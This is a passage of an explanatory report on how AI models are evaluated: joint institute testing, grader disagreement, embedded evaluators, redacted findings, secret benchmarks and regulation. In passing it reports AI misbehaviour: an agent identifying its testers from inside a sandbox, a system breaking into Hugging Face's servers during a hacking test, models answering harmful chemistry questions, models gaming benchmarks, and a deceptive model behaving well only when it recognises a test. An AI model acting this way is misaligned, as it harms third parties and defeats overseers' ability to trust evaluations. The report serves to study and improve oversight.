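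Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 45 per cent. Even consistent success would not show that the model could break into a well-protected company, because the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate route for the attacker. The joint assessment gives one set of results for both institutes, so it cannot show whether they would have reached the same scores separately.

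### DualChem

CAISI also develops tests with private companies. DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with Scale AI, came out in October 2026. Its 600 questions cover chemistry that could serve harmless or harmful purposes, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level knowledge reviewed them. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), about 30 leading models typically answered half the questions correctly, and the best got roughly 67 per cent.

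The models' judgement of risk seems a bigger concern than their accuracy. They often rated the danger of a question differently from the experts, and they usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

Scale also wanted to learn how much a novice gains from using a model, but DualChem can't measure that directly because no novices take part. A model that answers 67 per cent of the questions may help someone who already has a laboratory but be useless to someone who can't carry out the steps. Only an uplift study could measure the novice's gain. In the partnership, the government chose the subject and knows the risks, while Scale knows how to build tests. But Scale also works for private companies, and Meta, which develops its own models,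 bought 49 per cent of it in 2025, so CAISI's involvement is important for the benchmark's neutrality.

### UK AISI's tests and shared software

UK AISI began testing models for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology soon after it opened in late 2023. In 2024, it and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before the models were released. More recently, it has built simulated company networks in which an agent must carry out a long attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one.

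UK AISI's software may have done more than its results to make scores comparable. The institute released Inspect, a framework for building and running evaluations, in April 2024 and later added dozens of ready-made tests. Other institutes can run the same code, as CAISI did for V4 Pro, instead of writing their own from a description. In June 2026, UK AISI opened up more of its research software through the Engineering Playbook. Newer tools include Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work through a long transcript, and optstop, which stops running an item early once its result is no longer uncertain.

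Laboratories that share software avoid accidental differences between their tests, but they can also all end up with the same fault. They would be more likely to notice it if one of them used a different program. Singapore's institute has its own framework, Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company), which evaluators can use as an independent check.

UK AISI has also found that raising the compute limit changes both agents' scores and how fast the leading models seem to improve. CAISI's limit of a million weighted tokens may therefore affect its estimates of the lag between American and Chinese models, if the two groups benefit differently from a higher limit.

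The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, can also run technical tests. It was one of three institutions that ran hacking evaluations in the International Network's 2025 exercise on agents. But it relies partly on contractors, and a 2025 Commission tender offered about €9 million for outside help evaluating the risks of general-purpose models.

### Three joint testing exercises

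The International Network's members have tested the same models together three times. These exercises are the closest thing in AI to an interlaboratory comparison, although their organisers mainly wanted to improve testing methods.

| Exercise | Models | Tests | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading, knowledge in 14 languages | US, UK, Singapore |
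| Early 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with extra runs by Japan and Australia |
| Mid-2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and Korea |
| Mid-2025, hacking | Two unnamed open models | Cybench and Intercode | UK, EU, Australia |

In the clearest comparison, from the first exercise, Singapore's institute measured the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, at 89.9 per cent, the UK's at 94.8 and the US's at 96.4, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. All three had shown the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step. When they shared code and transcripts, they traced the differences to how their programs extracted the final answer and how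 much text they allowed. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2 per cent.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, the institutes deliberately gave the same model different prompts. It scored 82.7 when the US institute gave it detailed instructions and told it to reason step by step, 77.5 when Singapore's gave it basic instructions and four solved examples, and 73.3 when the UK's gave it basic instructions alone. The highest and lowest scores were more than nine points apart.

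Metrologists have a standard way to judge such gaps. They divide the difference between two results by their combined uncertainty:

E = (x₁ − x₂) / √(U₁² + U₂²)

Each U is usually twice the standard error, and an E above 1 means that the stated uncertainties don't explain the difference. The US and UK results on SQuAD 2.0 have standard errors of about 0.3 and 0.4 points, so E is 9.4. On GSM8K, the 1.6-point gap that remains after the corrections still gives an E of 1.02. The true disagreement is probably worse than these values suggest, because the standard errors include variation from the choice of questions, and both institutes used the same questions.

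The second exercise tested safeguards rather than capabilities, but it also showed how much a score can depend on the grader. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI judge with human annotators from the institutes. The judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5 per cent of answers in six of the ten languages, and the highest rate was 18.9 per cent, in Japanese. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, the annotators found 81 unacceptable, and the AI judge identified only 41 of those. The model's acceptability rate would therefore be 80 per cent with the human graders and 90 per cent with the AI judge. The judge often accepted answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway.

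Human graders aren't a fixed reference either. French and English annotators reached different verdicts on very similar answers about disabling copyright protection. Canada's institute found that one request about *The Waste Land* was harmless under Canadian law because the poem's copyright had expired there. The annotators in this exercise could also see the AI judge's verdicts, which may have influenced their own.

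Japan's separate run shows how hard it is to compare results between institutes when their graders also differ. In that run, which used an automatic grader, attacks designed to override instructions succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time on one model in Japanese. In the main results, which rely on Singapore's runs and human grading, they succeeded roughly 50 per cent of the time on at least one model. The grader, the model's hosting or both could explain the gap.

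In the third exercise, the annotators did not see the AI judges' verdicts. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, report that one judge disagreed with the annotators on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23 to 41 per cent. Agents seem harder to grade than conversations, though the tasks and models had also changed. For example, annotators failed an agent that started on a malicious request and then paused to ask a question, while some AI judges passed it because it never finished the request.

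For the hacking tests, the UK, the EU and Australia first ran the same baseline, with ten attempts per task, to align their set-ups. Each then changed different settings. Removing a tool or rewording the agent's prompt had no significant effect, while higher temperatures made one of the two models perform worse. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 5 million hardly helped that model, although it had run out of tokens on about 81 per cent of its failed Cybench tasks.

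The institutes analysed the results together in a mixed model with terms for the AI model, task, budget, tools, prompt and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test. Such a term would have estimated how much results differed between institutes under the same conditions, as long as several institutes had run the same settings.

### What a proper comparison would add

A better comparison would start with a fixed reference model. It would need open weights so that every laboratory could run an identical copy with the same software and numerical precision. An evaluator could test it before each new model, much as a chemist measures a certified sample before testing an unknown one. A score outside the expected range would reveal a fault in the set-up.

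Laboratories would occasionally need to replace the reference model. The two models in the 2025 hacking tests gained little from larger budgets, so testing them would not have revealed a harness that cuts off stronger models too early. Laboratories could run the old and new reference models side by side for a while to keep the record continuous.

Graders need a separate reference, because two laboratories can produce identical transcripts and still score them differently. The reference could be a few hundred transcripts with labels that experts have agreed on, including examples of cheating, borderline cases and answers in several languages. With it, the evaluators in the second exercise could have learned in advance that their AI judge missed about half of the unacceptable Japanese answers. Where the right label depends on national law, the set should give a label for each country.

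The organisers should then publish the spread between laboratories. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of the three institutes' scores was 3.4 points before the corrections and 0.9 afterwards. The first figure better indicates how far off a single laboratory's score might be, since most laboratories don't have two others checking their work. Correcting results after a comparison can also hide errors. Singapore's low score prompted a search for faults, but nobody might have looked if all three institutes had made the same mistake. Laboratories should therefore submit their results before seeing anyone else's, and the report should keep the original figures.

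Three laboratories are too few to estimate a spread well. If their errors follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the estimate, at 95 per cent confidence. With all ten members of the Network, the range would narrow to between 0.7 and 1.8 times the estimate. A test like GSM8K is cheap to run, so including all ten would mostly require staff time and coordination.

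### Accrediting private evaluators

Governments can't test every model for every user, so much of the work will fall to private evaluators. In other fields, accreditation helps customers judge private laboratories. NIST already accredits testing and calibration laboratories through its National Voluntary Laboratory Accreditation Program. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for competent laboratories, including staff skills, records, impartiality and valid methods. It also requires laboratories to compare their results with those of other laboratories where they can.

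An accreditor of AI evaluators could use the same approach. It would inspect the evaluator's logs and code, check who pays for its work, and send it a reference model and a set of transcripts to score. An evaluator whose results fell outside the usual spread would have to find out why before gaining or keeping accreditation. These checks would catch faults like the ones in the first joint exercise. They would reveal less about the evaluator's skill at elicitation, since a laboratory can score an old reference model correctly and still fail to elicit a new model's full capabilities.

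The inspections and paperwork for accreditation may also cost more than a four-person university group can afford, although such a group may be the one that finds the fault in a popular benchmark. Accreditation should probably cover one type of test at a time, so that a small laboratory could qualify for question-and-answer tests in chemistry, for example, without proving that it can run a simulated network. Buyers would then need to understand that a laboratory accredited for one type of test may know little about others.

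### Capacity and speed

Limited staff and money affect public laboratories' results. CAISI left out one model's ARC-AGI-2 score because of technical problems, and the Kimi K3 assessment covered only a few tests because of how the model was hosted. Most results in the second and third joint exercises come from a single run. Repeating runs can be expensive. Ten runs of ARC-AGI-3 would cost about $170,000 to $500,000 at the prices ARC Prize paid to test GPT-6 Astra.

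Tests of dangerous abilities also require a secure laboratory. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in one of its isolated environments had worked out the institute's name and part of its research history, and had identified a member of staff. That experiment was harmless, but a real software project was attacked during a test that July. The institute has since changed its security and says there is more to do. Some of the money for new tests will have to be spent on containing them.

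Governments can assess a single model within weeks, but joint exercises take much longer. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 a week after the model's release, and CAISI's summary on GLM-5.2 took a month. By the time the Network published its multilingual results in June 2025, Gemma 2, one of the models tested, was about a year old. That delay arguably matters less for an exercise about methods, because a lesson about unreliable AI judges still applies to newer models. Delay matters more for AITE, which promises summary reports at least once a year, because a test can become saturated between two reports.

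### Changes of name and mission

The American institute has had three names in three years. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its name in 2025, and the International Network dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name later that year.

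The American changes coincided with a shift in which models were evaluated. In 2024 the institute and UK AISI published joint pre-release tests of American models. Since June 2025, all the model evaluations on NIST's list of the centre's work have focused on Chinese models, with American ones as the comparison. The first, in September 2025, was headlined "CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks", and its findings included censorship and the models' growing use abroad. These are legitimate subjects for a government, but they make the centre look less like a neutral operator. Chinese developers have little reason to trust it with unreleased models, and American customers learn less about the weaknesses of American products.

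Defenders can point to results that don't suit a political message. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and that GLM-5.2 might resist some attacks better than other Chinese open-weight models. It also chose its tests in advance, which limits its freedom to pick those that favour one side. Equally detailed reports on American models would be a stronger defence and would require few new tests, because CAISI already runs these models for comparison.

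The work has been more continuous than the names. The British and American institutes tested models together in 2024 and again in 2026, and they still share software. UK AISI presents the Network's new name as a commitment to rigorous evidence, and "measurement" describes the joint exercises better than "safety" did. Frequent renaming still causes practical problems for a body that writes standards. NIST now describes an older programme, which tests AI-generated content and the tools that detect it, as "an super intelligence testing and evaluation (T&E) program". In five years, readers may not realise from that phrase that the programme tested deepfake detectors.

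## Access, disclosure and incentives

An outside evaluator can test only what a developer provides. Until recently, that was often a model's final version, shortly before public release, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* adds that outsiders mostly worked through external interfaces, much as customers do.

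By then, the company's own staff may have used the model for months. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks arise during this internal use, for example if a model tries to corrupt its successor. In summer 2026, during a test of hacking ability, a system that used OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing (Taylor, 2026, *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). Apollo Research points out that the problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

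Jake Taylor helped set up CAISI's predecessor in 2023 and now runs an AI company. Taylor compares the usual way of testing AI to testing a computer chip only at the end of the production line. Chip makers measure at every step so that they can still correct faults. Taylor thinks the American institute should have had teams inside the AI companies from the start, but it lacked the money and the access.

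### What an evaluator needs

| An evaluator needs | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| Early and internal versions of the model | The test may cover a model that staff have already replaced |
| Safeguards off | A low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability |
| The model's full reasoning and its internal numbers | Signs that it recognised the test may stay hidden |
| A large computing budget | The score may still be rising when the money runs out |
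| Weeks rather than days | Elicitation will probably fall short of the developer's own |
| Contact with staff, and internal documents | Nobody outside can check how the company monitors and restricts the model |
| Freedom to publish | Readers may get only the findings that suit the developer |

Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need access to a model's internal numbers because a deceptive model that recognises a test could behave well until it is released, and its answers alone would not reveal the deception.

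In September 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR. Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), while Anthropic kept the right to require redactions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

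GovAI recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising alarms, which is more than either company has described so far. It would start by assessing how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models behave as intended, none of which a benchmark score would show.

### Who counts as independent

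The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organisations, set out terms for this work in an open letter with more than 100 signatories. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) would bar evaluators that AI companies own or govern, that do other significant business with them, or that accept payment contingent on their findings. The forum also asks for full editorial control, which is hard to reconcile with a developer's right to redact.

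Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, replies that the forum's own members are not very independent. Many of them share board members and advisers, and grew with funding from effective altruism, a charitable movement with a strong interest in extreme risks from AI. Some of their staff used to work for AI companies. Bak-Coleman cites the chief executive of Guidelight, who once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

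These ties are a reasonable concern, and the letter's conditions do not rule them out. They could bias an evaluator in either direction. A former employee may trust the company too much, while a funder worried about catastrophe may prefer alarming results, and there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out. Excluding everyone with such ties would also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. A more practical approach would be to give evaluators with different funders the same access and publish their disagreements, which the letter also recommends.

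Access can also produce little that others can use. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, says in the EconoTimes article that the evaluator's expertise and repeatable tests matter too. An evaluator who reads internal documents for a month may form a well-founded opinion, but other people can treat it as evidence only if they can examine the reasons for it.

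### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic shows both the benefits and the limits of access. METR committed the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Anthropic also provided internal figures on training methods, computing power and unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.

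The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same data, other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
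| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

Adding the latest internal models changed the estimate, which had been about 1.7, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which is evidence against confirmation bias.

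However, METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. METR could state its overall conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and say which findings depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This is far better than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement. That requires a lot of trust, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

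Anthropic's reason has merit. If the missing pages describe a cheaper way to train models, publishing them could speed up the race that worries METR. But that argument applies to publication, not to every kind of disclosure. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Byrne replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December (Byrne, 2026). A committee of MPs could not easily judge the technical evidence by itself, but it could ask UK AISI to read the report on its behalf.

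### What developers choose to report

Developers usually decide which test results to publish, and a selection of accurate results can still mislead. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model scored an average of 0.7 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on six of the nine benchmarks but 4.8 points lower across all nine. A developer could have reported only the first figure. Developers can also publish results for only the best of many variants of a model.

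The wording of a result can mislead too. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in a private version of the same report was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

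The public wording matched the central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which matters most near a threshold. Suppose a company must add safeguards once a factor reaches 2, and its estimate is 1.9 with a standard error of 0.2. If the error follows a bell curve, there is about a 31 per cent chance that the factor is already above 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without the private version, METR could not have seen how close Anthropic's own estimate was to 2.

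### Secret government tests

Governments keep test results and methods secret as well. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 directed US security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. A model that reaches the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government may ask the developer for up to 30 days' access before the model goes to selected partners. On 3 August, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. The next day, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the White House had not disclosed the document, the metrics or the starting date.

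Some of this secrecy has good reasons besides keeping test items out of training data. A realistic test of biological or hacking skill may contain instructions that would help an attacker. A developer who knows the exact threshold could also train or present a model so that it scores just below.

Outsiders can't find the errors in a classified benchmark. Serious faults in SWE-bench Verified survived expert review, and a classified benchmark may well contain similar ones that far fewer people could notice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects in particular that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. These centres have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict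 outside work, so they don't depend on AI developers for money.

Taylor wants CAISI to publish a second set of tests alongside the classified ones. He answers the objection about secrecy by comparing the tests to the algorithms that protect federal computer systems, which are public and which people trust because anyone can try to break them. The analogy supports publishing methods but not test items. An encrypted message stays safe when the algorithm is public because the key is still secret, and in a capability test the items play the role of the key. A government could therefore publish the kinds of task, the number of tasks, the grading method and the size of the uncertainty, while keeping the items and perhaps the exact threshold secret.

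### Tests in which neither side reveals its data

Software can partly resolve the conflict between keeping information secret and checking AI systems. In March 2026, CAISI (2026) announced joint research with OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for computing on data that stays with its owner. The two organizations want to evaluate AI systems even when the data, model or benchmark must stay confidential.

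In the simplest arrangement, the evaluator sends a program to the owner of the private data. The owner inspects and runs it, then returns only the result. If the owner is an AI developer, this protects the model but exposes the test items.

A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions. It is a part of a processor whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's operator can't read it. The two sides first agree on a testing program. Once the enclave produces a cryptographic proof that it is running that program, each side releases a key to its encrypted files. The enclave then runs the test and outputs only the score. A digital fingerprint of the model lets the evaluator check later that the developer released the same version. Both sides still have to trust the chip's maker. Purely mathematical methods don't require that trust, but they are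 usually far too slow for a large language model.

Even a bare score can leak information. Suppose a model gets 151 of 200 secret items right, and 150 right when one particular item is left out. The developer now knows that the model's answer to that item was correct. Evaluators can hide single items by adding random noise to every count they release. In differential privacy, the standard method, a parameter ε sets the privacy allowance, and a smaller ε means more privacy. With the usual kind of noise, its standard deviation is

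√2 / ε items

With an ε of 0.5, the noise is about 2.8 items, or 1.4 percentage points on a 200-item test. The sampling error at this score is about 3 points, so the noise adds little to the total error. But every released score uses up some of the allowance. If the developer wants scores for ten versions of the model from the same allowance, each gets an ε of 0.05 and 14 points of noise, which makes the scores nearly useless.

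More seriously, a sealed test prevents people from reading the transcripts, which is how evaluators catch cheating and broken graders. An AI reviewer could work inside the enclave, but nobody would see what it missed. Sealed tests seem best for question-and-answer benchmarks with reliable answer keys. They would not have solved the problem METR faced, because METR's evidence included interviews and internal forecasts that people had to interpret.

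### South Korea's model contest

South Korea's government is running a contest among companies to build a national foundation model, a general-purpose model that others can build products on. In the second round, in August 2026, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert judgement for 35 and user ratings for 25, according to 서 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*. Motif Technologies scored highest of all the teams on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but it trailed in the expert and user assessments, and the government eliminated it.

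This could happen because the benchmarks and everything else were weighted 40 to 60. A team that leads by 9 per cent of the available points on the benchmarks and trails by 6 per cent on everything else ends up level (40 × 0.09 = 60 × 0.06). Some people accused the industry of "benchmaxxing", or training for the test. Motif's result is consistent with that but doesn't establish it, because experts and users may have valued things the index doesn't measure. Park Seung-hee, an executive at a Korean data company, points out in 서's article that user ratings also depend on the interface and tools around a model.

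On 4 September, Artificial Analysis revised the index and raised the share of private tests from 20 to 40 per cent. Many in South Korea suspected a connection with Motif's elimination. The company's co-founder George Cameron denied this in an interview with ZDNet Korea (장, 2026, *한국 온 조지 카메론 AA 창업자 "AAII 개편, 모티프 독파모 탈락과 무관"*). He said that the private share had been growing for some time and that the same method applies to every model. The revision came too late to affect the second round, and it makes sense whatever prompted it. If targeted training adds 10 points to every public test and nothing to the private ones, it would raise the old index by 8 points and the new one by 6.

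The revision did show how much a ranking can depend on the version of an index. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra ranked below Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. A day later it ranked second, behind Claude Fable 5.1, although none of the models had changed. A government that uses an outside index to decide who gets public money should therefore fix the version in advance.

Korean experts disagree about how to run the third round. Kim Jang-hyun of Sungkyunkwan University wants precise targets in advance, so that companies can prepare and accept the outcome. Ahn Kwang-seob of Sejong University warns that repeated use of old benchmarks encourages training for the test. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would give an outside index at most 20 to 30 per cent of the weight, because otherwise the national budget would go towards optimising for a foreign leaderboard. These aims partly conflict, but a government could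 announce the abilities, weights and grading rules early and keep the questions secret.

### The measurement trap

The Korean dispute illustrates a problem that Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco consider general in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they will be assessed optimise the measure instead of the goal behind it. Volkswagen engineers did this deliberately by writing software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran. Gasser and colleagues argue that the problem is worse in AI because a model can learn to optimise for the test without anyone telling it to. They think harder benchmarks only delay the problem, since every measure becomes less reliable under enough pressure to optimise it.

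One proposal is for evaluators to use several measures that constrain each other, and for overseers to check regularly whether each still tracks what it was meant to track. Warning signs include sudden saturation, and benchmark scores that rise without matching gains in real use. The proposal would also give every major evaluation framework a sunset clause, so that it lapses unless somebody shows that it still works.

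These proposals are sensible, but parts of the argument go too far. A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test, whereas Gasser and colleagues write that models absorb the lessons of an evaluation while it is under way. The adaptation happens later, when the developer trains the next version, so keeping the test items out of training could interrupt it. NIST's long-running face-recognition tests on unseen photographs also suggest that decay is not inevitable on every test.

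The alternative to a flawed public measure is often a company's own claim. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts that evaluations give imperfect information but considers them far better than policy without evidence. That seems right as long as people who use a score know its faults. An official who knows that a benchmark has leaked can discount its results, but has no comparable way to discount a company's statement that its model is safe. A bad measure does more harm than none if a good score automatically brings permission, because people then stop looking for other evidence.

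### What the law requires

The EU has the strongest legal powers over testing. Its AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, and the code of practice adds requirements on validity. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Gasser and colleagues note that the Act also requires monitoring after release and reports of serious incidents for high-risk systems such as hiring software.

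American companies mostly work under voluntary commitments. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, includes a pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), six companies have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against.

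Three proposals in Congress, none of which is law, would go further. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares them.

| Rule | Status | What it would mean for measurement |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers must evaluate the riskiest models, and the Commission can run its own tests |
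| White House Accord | Voluntary | Outside auditors by the end of 2026, minimum standards for controls by the end of January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Government evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

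A limit on how fast capabilities grow would need the most precise measurement. METR's main estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If a law allowed capabilities to grow at most twice as fast as before, METR's eleven weeks of privileged access would not have settled whether Anthropic was complying. The finding would also depend on the scale used, since equal steps on an index may not be equal gains in ability.

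Some of the necessary authority may already exist. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that US laws on performance measurement, evidence-based policy and public purchasing already support continuous evaluation of AI systems. Taylor considers purchasing the quickest way to begin. Agencies could require every system they buy to come with public test evidence, including the method and the uncertainty in the results. NIST has run a similar scheme for cryptographic products since 1995, and that scheme created a market for products that pass.

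### Compulsory or voluntary tests

Compulsory common tests would stop developers from choosing the benchmarks on which they look best, and would also cover the companies that most need testing. Under a voluntary scheme, a developer who expects a bad result can stay out or leave, so the published results make the industry look better than it is. Competition adds to the pressure to avoid testing, because a careful company pays for months of outside testing while its rivals release their models.

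One argument for voluntary testing is speed. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. By then, a test named in the law could be obsolete, and every developer would have had time to train for it. Developers who cooperate can also give deeper access than a regulator might win in court. Anthropic gave METR its internal forecasts though no law required it, and a company that expects a fine may write fewer candid documents.

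Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded by the leading AI companies, that would test models they voluntarily submit up to 30 days before release. Taylor objects that this puts measurement inside the institutions being measured. A mandatory levy on the companies, paid to a public body, would make the testers less dependent on them, since no company could threaten to withdraw its money after a bad result.

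Legislators could mandate access for evaluators and publication of every result from an agreed set of tests, but let a technical institute choose and replace the tests. Developers could still redact trade secrets from public reports, but a second evaluator with the same access would have to confirm that the conclusions follow from the full evidence. For METR's assessment, at least one other team would have to read the redacted pages and make its own estimate before seeing METR's.
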